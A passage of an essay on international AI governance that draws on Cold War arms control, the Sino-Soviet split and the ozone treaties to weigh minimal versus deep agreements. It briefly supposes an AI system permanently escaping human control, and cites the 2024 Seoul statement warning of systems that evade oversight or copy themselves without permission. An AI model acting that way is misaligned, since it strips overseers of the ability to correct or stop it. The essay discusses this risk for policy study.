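The dependence is real whoever points it out, and it creates a conflict with the control clause. No foreign company can switch off a model that a ministry has downloaded, but for the same reason nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Campaigners have suggested a "termination principle", under which people must be able to shut a system down immediately. This could rule out open release of the most capable models. The Egyptian government might regard that as losing control of its AI to companies in California, even though humanity as a whole would have more control.

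Xi Jinping has warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. Analysts cited in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) say the phrase draws on China's own story about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. But China is also one of the two leading AI powers, whose position a freeze would protect. Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that delegates at a July conference in Shanghai worried about advanced computing becoming concentrated in rich economies. A treaty run by Washington and Beijing would not necessarily change that.

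### Paying for unequal effects

Supporters can fairly say that every security policy has unequal effects, and that governments can compensate the losers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on training is worth 8 to each of two countries because it makes catastrophe less likely. It also sets the leading country back by 3 and a country trying to catch up by 10, so the leader gains 5 overall and the other country loses 2. If the leader hands over something worth 3, it gains 2 and the other country gains 1, so both have a reason to sign, though the effects remain unequal.

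The payment works only if the second country believes in the danger. If that country thinks the risk is negligible, it sees no value in the limit and would need more than 10 to agree. The leader gains only 5 from the limit, so it wouldn't pay that much.

It also matters what the leader hands over. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, Ahmad (2026) recalls the bargain that US President Dwight Eisenhower offered the United Nations in 1953, under which America would share peaceful nuclear technology such as reactors and medical isotopes. Ahmad asks whether poorer countries will own AI or merely rent it. Renting is safer for the treaty, because inspectors can watch a data centre and its owner can cut off a dangerous user, but it leaves the customer dependent. Ownership would compensate poorer countries better but would be riskier. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a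 reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Sharing money, or medicines and vaccines developed with AI, would be safer than sharing large numbers of chips, but it wouldn't give a country the capacity to build its own systems.

Money also can't easily make up for some of the losses. A country could receive generous aid and still have no vote on when the limits end. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that developing countries want a larger role in shaping the rules, and Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has called for a UN convention on AI. The civil-society groups' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (Association for Progressive Communications, 2026) goes further and asks for AI governance led by the Global South. To give these countries a say, the United States and China would have to share control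 of the agreement, which would make it fairer but could also make it slower to act in an emergency.

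## Cold War agreements between ideological rivals

American and Soviet leaders signed arms agreements for almost thirty years while each side hoped the other's political system would disappear. These agreements are the best historical evidence for step 4 of the argument, that rivals who share little beyond a wish to survive can agree on binding rules. Some of the rules worked well, but the Soviet Union secretly broke one on an enormous scale, and the two countries' combined arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years after the first agreements.

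### An interest that enemies share

In the 1950s the American and Soviet governments both offered plans for general and complete disarmament, but each deliberately ordered the steps so that the other would reject them, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019). The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin proposed something more modest in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that even enemies have a common interest in "the avoidance of war that neither side wants", in reducing the costs and risks of the arms race, and in limiting the violence if war breaks out. Schelling (2005) wrote, in an essay first published in 1960, that a gain for the Russians need not be a loss for the Americans, because both can lose.

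In October 1960, a new American radar station in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. The Soviet Union would have gained nothing from an American response to a false alarm, so both governments had reason to want a quick way to clear up such mistakes. Rivals can cooperate in this way without being friends or reducing their weapons. Schelling and Halperin thought an agreement might allow more of some weapons, and they set no final goal because people can't forget how to build bombs.

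A government can also exploit a shared fear. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, recalls that in July 1961, with the Soviet Union threatening West Berlin, Schelling sent President John F. Kennedy a memo on how to use nuclear weapons if necessary. He advised using them to frighten Soviet leaders with the risk of general war, and treated the destruction of targets as incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, later described the flaw in this approach. If one side fires three weapons, the other may fire six, and eventually somebody decides it would be better to strike first with everything. Gavin thinks both of Schelling's ideas shaped American policy. The superpowers' common interest in survival gave them a reason to cooperate, but it also let them test each other's nerve.

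### The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing

The Soviet Union and China professed the same ideology, so their quarrel over nuclear war is a good test of whether survival outranks ideology. It began with a speech that the Chinese leader Mao Zedong gave in Moscow on 18 November 1957 to Communist parties from around the world. In the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, he estimates that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or possibly more. Even if half of them died, he says, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

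Mao called the prospect of such a war "very scary", assumed that the imperialists would start it, and urged his allies to use every means to get fifteen years of peace. China also had no atomic bomb, which gave its government an obvious reason to say that the bomb didn't frighten it.

Mao also expected half of humanity to survive. A war that killed 1.35 billion people would not violate the survival standard, so someone could accept the standard and still agree with the whole speech. He came closer to dismissing extinction itself in January 1955, when he told Finland's ambassador that blowing up the Earth would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system. He may have meant this as philosophy or only as bravado.

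The Soviet party leadership answered him in an open letter, which *Pravda* published on 14 July 1963. The CPSU Central Committee (1963) wrote that people of different classes could unite to prevent war because the atomic bomb "does not draw class distinctions". (In another common translation, the bomb does not observe the class principle.) The committee argued that a nuclear attack on a capitalist country would kill millions of workers for every monopolist. It asked who would build the beautiful future if the exploiters and the exploited were both buried, and whether the Chinese had consulted the workers of the countries they were prepared to see destroyed.

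These are Marxist reasons for survival. The Soviet leaders wanted communism, and communism needed living workers, so they had to avoid nuclear war, as step 1 of the argument predicts. They gave up very little else. In the letter, they favoured destroying capitalism through class struggle, quoted Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, calling wars of liberation "not only permissible but even unavoidable", and promised to use nuclear weapons if the imperialists attacked.

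In their letter, the Soviet leaders also explained how a Communist could make agreements with imperialists, who according to the Chinese could never be trusted. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union had agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade. Eight months later the United States was still keeping its word. "It is not a matter of believing, but of sober calculation," they wrote. They seemed to trust this kind of practical arrangement more than a declaration of shared belief. China had signed a joint Communist statement in 1960 that world war could be averted, but the Soviet leaders now concluded that China had only been manoeuvring.

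The Soviet Union published the letter as part of a power struggle with China, and it presents the Chinese position in its harshest form. The Soviets had refused to give China a sample bomb in 1959, and they published the letter the day before opening talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. China denounced the resulting treaty as a fraud that would preserve the other powers' monopoly. In September 1963, the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* was still responding to Chinese attacks on the treaty. China tested its own bomb a year later.

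So the dispute shows that a shared ideology was not enough to produce a shared policy on nuclear war, even though two ideological enemies managed to agree on part of such a policy. It doesn't show a country choosing ideology over human survival. The Soviet Union and the United States each had a large arsenal and could expect to suffer from the other's. China had no arsenal to protect and stood to lose from a rule that made it harder to build one.

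### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, in 1946, was also the most ambitious. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, told a United Nations commission on 14 June that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Its inspectors would be free to go anywhere, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

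The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with existing bombs destroyed first and controls imposed afterwards. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union was racing to build one, so the American proposal would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had its weapons. The plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

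*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article on the history of the bomb, suggests that leaders did not see the danger as the scientists who wanted international control did. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the threat, armies, alliances and industries had grown up around the weapons, and eliminating the weapons had become very difficult.

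Seventeen years later, in June 1963, the superpowers agreed to something much smaller, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow known as the hotline. During the Cuban crisis, which nearly ended in disaster, Kennedy and Khrushchev had waited hours for each other's messages. The agreement banned nothing and needed no inspectors. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the planes it was sending were only going to help the ship. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026 has a similar purpose.

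The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Governments had wanted a complete ban, but seismographs couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so verification would have required on-site inspections. The Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The negotiators therefore limited the ban to tests that each side could detect from a distance.

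The treaty worked as a public health measure. Radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests had been turning up in milk and children's teeth. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Both countries moved their tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

### Counting missiles in 1972

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed three texts in Moscow in May 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles because such defences could make both countries less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that countries A and B have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by A would destroy 700 of B's. B could still fire 300 in return, so A has no reason to attack. But if A builds 300 reliable interceptors, it could attack and then stop everything B had left. B can see this coming,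 so it builds more missiles, or in a crisis it fires first.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two defended sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. Each government thereby accepted that the other would remain able to destroy it.

The companion agreement, known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States with 1,054, though the Americans had more bombers and more warheads. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. The parties relied on "national technical means", mostly spy satellites, to check compliance, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

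SALT I limited missile silos, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites couldn't see. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles that carried three, and the Soviet Union soon did much the same. A country could keep to the agreement and still triple the number of cities its land-based missiles could hit.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to pull the radar down. The treaty ended in 2002 when the United States, no longer facing a Soviet Union, withdrew so that it could build missile defences.

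The third text from Moscow, the Basic Principles of Relations, contained general commitments rather than numerical limits. Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to base their relations on "peaceful coexistence", to do their utmost to avoid nuclear war, and not to seek "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense. American officials took this as a promise of Soviet restraint in Asia and Africa. But Soviet doctrine held that peaceful coexistence was compatible with supporting wars of liberation, as the 1963 letter had openly stated. When the Soviet Union backed Cuban troops in Angola in 1975, many Americans thought it had broken the agreement, while Soviet leaders saw no contradiction. By spring 1976, President Gerald Ford had stopped using the word "détente", the name for the policy of relaxing tensions.

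### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It set up no inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States both had a veto.

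Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, helped administer it, and then greatly expanded its own programme, hiding much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

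Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, had believed that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found no sign of a programme. Regular inspections might have reassured people like him much earlier and also exposed the Soviet programme.

### Reagan, Gorbachev and what is left

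In November 1985 President Ronald Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Geneva and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration did not commit either country to giving up any weapons, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991.

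Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice, and lived for years outside a missile factory in the other country to check what left it. Khrushchev had refused far more limited inspections in 1963. Gorbachev accepted these while he was opening up Soviet society, so the strictest inspections came when the ideological rivalry was already fading.

The table gives approximate numbers of warheads, leaving out retired ones. The American figures come mostly from declassified records, and the Soviet and Russian figures are outside estimates.

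| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | Total | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Baruch Plan |
| 1963 | 28,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 | Hotline and test ban |
| 1972 | 27,000 | 14,000 | 41,000 | ABM Treaty and SALT I |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | 63,000 | Peak, a year before the INF Treaty |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 4,300 | 8,000 | Last full year of New START |

The combined number of American and Soviet nuclear warheads roughly doubled in the 23 years after the hotline and the test ban. The later cuts were very large, but most came as the Cold War was ending or afterwards, when the two countries had much less to fight about.

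Most of the treaties behind those cuts are no longer in force. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

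Six months after the expiry there were no talks, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). Russia had offered to keep the old limits for a time, while the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

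The sentence from Geneva has outlasted these treaties. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody must fight one. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, complains that the only war the declaration mentions is one that hasn't happened, and points out that even Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 summit statement named Afghanistan.

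A later leader of the Chinese party has therefore endorsed the position that the Soviet party defended against Mao. Three governments with very different values do agree about survival, but their agreement does not currently limit any country's arsenal.

### Why the superpowers signed

Fear of nuclear war certainly contributed to the Cold War agreements, since the hotline came only eight months after the Cuban crisis. But leaders in 1963 mostly feared a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people, so the agreements are weaker evidence of a shared fear of extinction than supporters of the survival standard would like. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had raised the possibility that everyone might die, but scientists did not publish detailed studies of "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests, until 1983. Fear also doesn't explain the timing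 well. If it had been enough to produce agreement, the Baruch Plan should have had a better chance, and the arsenals should not have doubled after 1963.

Parity, cost and alliance politics better explain the timing of these agreements. In 1946 any freeze would have left only the United States with the bomb. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so neither country was giving up its chance to compete by agreeing to limits. Missile defences were expensive and probably wouldn't have worked, and in 1969 the US Senate had split evenly over paying for them. Nixon also wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and his recent visit to Beijing gave Soviet leaders a reason to seek better relations with Washington too. In 1987 Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons. He also had a strong military reason to want the American INF missiles out of West Germany, because they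 could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

But these motives don't explain why the two countries chose to limit defences. When American officials proposed doing so at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was indignant, because he thought it was moral to protect one's own people and immoral to build weapons that killed others. His government still signed the ABM Treaty five years later.

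The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that shared expert ideas were decisive. A small community of American scientists and strategists developed the theory that defences could make war more likely, and carried it into government under Kennedy. Gavin adds that Schelling and Halperin's book was circulating among Kennedy's officials within weeks of the inauguration. The Americans also argued for the theory with Soviet scientists at private meetings, until enough people in Moscow accepted it. The idea at least gave both governments the same reason to stop building defences, but its influence is hard to separate from that of cost. Soviet leaders might have dropped their objections to limiting defences anyway once they saw how expensive a working system would be.

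Fear of a catastrophic war probably made both sides willing to look for limits, but they accepted limits only once they were roughly equal, and they needed a theory to decide which weapons to limit. An AI agreement might need all three. The dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists are perhaps the closest thing to Adler's community, though they have not yet produced a theory of AI safety as definite as the one behind the ABM Treaty.

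### Threats to all humanity

Shortly before his death in 2023, Nathan Sears, the Canadian scholar who had proposed "existential security" as an alternative to national security, finished a dissertation on why great powers so often fail to protect humanity as a whole. Its abstract, reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, explains that no world authority can act for humanity, so protecting it depends on the great powers agreeing. They usually don't, because they fear one another more than the common threat. Sears examined the attempt to control atomic energy up to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what the leaders believed.

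How often governments have failed depends on what counts as success. Belfield (2023) reports in *Nathan Sears* that Sears counted the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons and nuclear winter as threats that the great powers had agreed to treat as existential. Sears counted climate change, the loss of biodiversity, AI and the proposal to ban nuclear weapons altogether among the failures. Belfield doubted that the biological weapons treaty belonged on the first list, since the Soviet Union responded to it by building the largest biological weapons programme ever. Citing Adler, he suggested the limits on missile defence as a better example of cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter and conclude that every attempt to get nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a threat to all humanity has failed so far.

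Sears's three main cases do not include the protection of the ozone layer, where governments did much better. Even so, the record gives little reason to expect rivals to act together simply because they face the same danger. The ABM Treaty suggests that they may do so when it also suits their national interests. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, would reply that humanity's survival is a national interest, because a policy that ends in nuclear war also fails to protect the nation.

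Some of Sears's readers have applied his argument to AI. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by a former OpenAI researcher, for presenting AI as a contest between nations. It argues that this description helps create the dangerous race the essay claims only to predict. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* examined 25 texts from governments, technical organisations and the media, and found that they presented AI both as a weapon in the hands of enemies and as a risk to everyone. By Sears's theory, much depends on which description leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

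### From warheads to AI systems

Cold War negotiators restricted what they could check, and AI negotiators will probably have to do the same. Satellites may be able to find a large data centre as easily as a missile silo, but they can't show what its chips are computing. AI resembles biological weapons more than missiles in this respect, because a laboratory working on a vaccine looks much like one working on a plague. Inspections would therefore matter even more than they did for the missile treaties. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. A treaty that limits chips could similarly leave better training methods unrestricted, which is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would restrict research as well.

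The superpowers also had time to make mistakes. They built tens of thousands of additional warheads after their first agreements and survived, partly because no single warhead could end the world. They could fix a badly designed treaty in the next round of talks. If one sufficiently capable AI system could permanently escape human control, governments might not have twenty years to strengthen weak agreements.

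The nuclear danger was also much easier to see. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and governments could measure the explosions and the fallout. Each superpower knew that the other could destroy it. "We know their destructive power full well," the Soviet letter said of thermonuclear weapons. Nobody can say this about superintelligence, and informed people still disagree sharply about how dangerous it is. People also disagreed about the bomb at first, according to the summary of the 2026 journal article. A demonstration settled much of that dispute, but an equivalent demonstration of loss of control might come too late.

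People may not prioritise a danger even when they recognise it. The same summary cites surveys from the Cold War and later in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them. Most of them didn't name it among their country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they felt they could do nothing about it. Deterrence benefited people alive at the time but left much of the risk to later generations.

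Money may be the greatest difference between nuclear weapons and AI. An extra thousand warheads cost a government a fortune and earned it nothing, so finance ministries had a reason to support arms control, and Schelling and Halperin listed saving money among the interests that enemies shared. AI systems earn money for the companies that build them, and more capable systems usually earn more. The summary quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who describe AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, except the top one, which blows up the ladder and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A company or government that cares mainly about the next few years will always be tempted to build a more capable system.

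## Whether minimal agreement leads to deeper cooperation or replaces it

The hotline and the test ban of 1963 were small agreements, and the superpowers took another 24 years to agree to abolish a whole class of missiles. Admirers of the early agreements will say that they prepared the way for the later treaty, while critics will say that they made a growing danger look manageable in the meantime. Step 5 of the argument for starting from survival includes the claim that a minimal rule doesn't block deeper cooperation. Most supporters also hope and expect that the rule will help.

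### Floor and ceiling

Later rules can build on even an agreement that contains very little. Officials from rival countries start to meet regularly and learn who can actually make decisions on the other side. They collect the same data, so they have less to argue about. Each government sees the other keep small promises and may then risk a larger one.

A minimal agreement can also limit further cooperation. If every party has to consent, the least willing one decides how much the text contains. Signing then reduces the pressure to do more, because a minister can answer worried voters by pointing to the agreement.

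Suppose three states are negotiating a rule whose strictness can range from 0 to 10. They prefer 2, 5 and 9, and each refuses anything stricter than it prefers. If all three have to agree, the rule can be no stricter than 2. The two stricter states could agree on 5 without the third, which might then follow no rule at all.

Whether the club is better than the weak rule depends on the danger. Where countries' efforts add up, as they do with pollution, the club is better because its total is 10, compared with 6 under the weak rule. If one careless country is enough to cause a disaster, the weak rule may be better because it leaves no country with an effort of 0.

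### From Vienna to Montreal

The best-known example of a minimal agreement is the one to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting upwards and destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which didn't limit any chemicals. It required countries to take "appropriate measures" within their means, and to control activities "should it be found" that these damaged the ozone layer.

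The convention was more definite about procedure. Countries had to cooperate on research and share their data. A conference with a permanent secretariat would meet regularly and could adopt protocols containing actual limits. If the parties to a protocol couldn't reach consensus on an amendment, two-thirds of those voting could adopt it, though it would bind only the countries that accepted it.

The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out those chemicals by 2000. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), continuous monitoring of the ozone layer helped the parties judge and revise the treaty. In 2016 they extended it to substitutes that don't harm ozone but warm the climate.

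The Montreal Protocol also reduced the least willing party's power to block stricter limits. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the tighter limits bind even parties that voted against them. Every country has now ratified the treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives expected recovery dates for the ozone layer of about 2040 for most of the world and 2066 for the Antarctic.

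The circumstances were unusually favourable, so the Vienna Convention may not explain all of this. Two months after governments adopted it, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American companies were also making progress on safe substitutes. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of incompletely theorized agreements, puts most weight on national interest in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined.

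Other countries needed more persuading. The United States wanted a 95% cut and the Europeans only a freeze, so 50% was a compromise. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years and, later, money, and it included the threat of trade sanctions against those who broke the rules. Britain's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had encouraged the British government to resist controls, but changed its mind once it saw a market for substitutes.

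The climate treaties show what can happen without these advantages. The 1992 framework convention on climate change also set up research, reporting and regular meetings, and left numerical limits for later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set some limits, but the United States refused to ratify it, China had no obligation to cut emissions, and world emissions kept rising. Sunstein notes that influential American analyses projected that Kyoto would cost the country more than it gained. The two conventions set up similar procedures, so those procedures can't explain why one led to much deeper cooperation than the other.

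An AI agreement would probably deepen fastest if companies found a way to get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that people can reliably control, much as a safe refrigerant can replace a harmful one. Without such systems, companies have a strong commercial reason to resist each new limit.

A gap in a first agreement can also last a long time. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that such emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The exemption remains in place after almost forty years of tightening the treaty's controls. Governments that leave military AI out of a first agreement, expecting to add it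 later, might find that exemption just as hard to remove.

### Good behaviour under undemanding treaties

In the early 1990s, several scholars noticed that countries mostly kept their treaties even when nobody punished violations. They concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought, and that advice and technical help could deal with most lapses. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected that countries complied because the treaties were easy to keep.

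We can learn little from a high rate of compliance with a treaty unless we know what the treaty required. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it.

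Deeper treaties generally create a bigger temptation to cheat. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Threatening two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. So countries that can't or won't punish cheating have to settle for shallow treaties, which they then keep.

Downs and colleagues give several examples of shallow agreements. SALT II, the 1979 successor to the first missile agreement, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. A plan to clean up the Mediterranean won consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution got worse. They also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, since most of the early reductions came before countries had ratified it.

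That seems fair about the United States in the short run, because it had good reason to cut CFCs anyway. It is less convincing about the rest of the century. In the projections that Sunstein reports, 50% of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the agreement. Most of the danger came from the growth of CFC use in other countries. The Environmental Protection Agency favoured strong controls and may have chosen assumptions that supported them, but the agreement's effect would still be large even if the projections were considerably exaggerated. A treaty can therefore require little of its strongest supporter at first and still greatly change what other countries do later.

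By their argument, compliance with an AI agreement does not prove progress. The United States and China have apparently kept their 2024 understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither is known to have planned to hand that decision to a machine. A better test would be whether an agreement had led a government to cancel or delay a system it otherwise wanted.

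Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed countries might set a demanding rule, enforce it, and admit others later. They say they do not know whether countries must choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

### Different duties for different countries

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the choice between a broad treaty and a deep one comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy. If two countries care strongly about a polluted sea and a third does not, the third can join by promising a small reduction in pollution, and the other two can still promise large ones.

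Gilligan's numerical example has five countries. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit of pollution and the fifth would emit two, for a total of six. A treaty among all five cuts the total to about 2.2, although the fifth country reduces its own emissions only to 1.34. If the other four exclude the fifth country, the total is about 3.5. Most of the four also make smaller cuts than they would under the five-country treaty, because they get nothing from the fifth country in return.

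The fifth country would be better off staying out and benefiting from everyone else's cuts. In the model it can't, because no treaty takes effect until every invited country accepts. Gilligan admits this is a limitation, since most real treaties take effect without some of the countries they concern.

The same idea applies to the three states that prefer strictness 2, 5 and 9. The table assumes that a state outside the club follows no rule, and that each state with its own duty will accept the strictness it prefers even when others do less.

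| Arrangement | First state | Second state | Third state | Total | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Club of two | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Different duties | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 | 2 |

Giving states different duties produces the highest total without leaving any state out, but it doesn't raise the weakest state above 2. This approach worked well for reducing CFCs because every tonne a country didn't emit helped. With a system that could escape human control, extra caution in two countries can't make up for carelessness in the third.

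Much of an AI agreement can still give countries different duties. Countries with the biggest data centres could accept the most inspections, rich countries could pay for testing, and poorer ones could report incidents in return for access to computing power. But the central ban on building uncontrollable systems would have to be the same for all. Gilligan gives Europe's single currency as another policy that members can't set at different levels, though governments did discuss letting a "hard core" of members adopt it first.

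Other research is mixed on whether to start broad or narrow. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of countries get shallower first trade deals but expect the problem to disappear in follow-up deals, which favours starting broad. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* describes an economic model in which a small coalition can grow large over time, and contrasts narrow, deep, long-lived agreements with broad, shallow, short-lived ones. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the question too simple because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another. An AI treaty might, for instance, require precise incident reports while leaving its ban on dangerous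 systems vague.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have tried broad but minimal agreement on AI in a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. None of the four main texts from these summits mentions human extinction, but the first two discuss catastrophe and control quite directly.

| Summit | Who signed | What the text said about catastrophe and control |
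|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and unintended problems of control |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Warned of systems that evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | Only general support for safety and a mention of the earlier summits |
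| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | Only general support for secure and trustworthy AI |

At the Seoul summit, the wording about loss of control became more specific, and China didn't sign. At the New Delhi summit, the United States, China and Britain all signed again, but the statement no longer included warnings about catastrophe or loss of control. This fits the idea that the least willing party limits what a joint statement can include, though that may not have been the only cause. France and India wanted their summits to deal more with investment, jobs and access to AI, so they would probably have shifted the focus anyway.

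The American and British refusals in Paris are also hard to rank by strictness. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The United States seems to have wanted less from the process, while Britain seems to have wanted more on governance and security.

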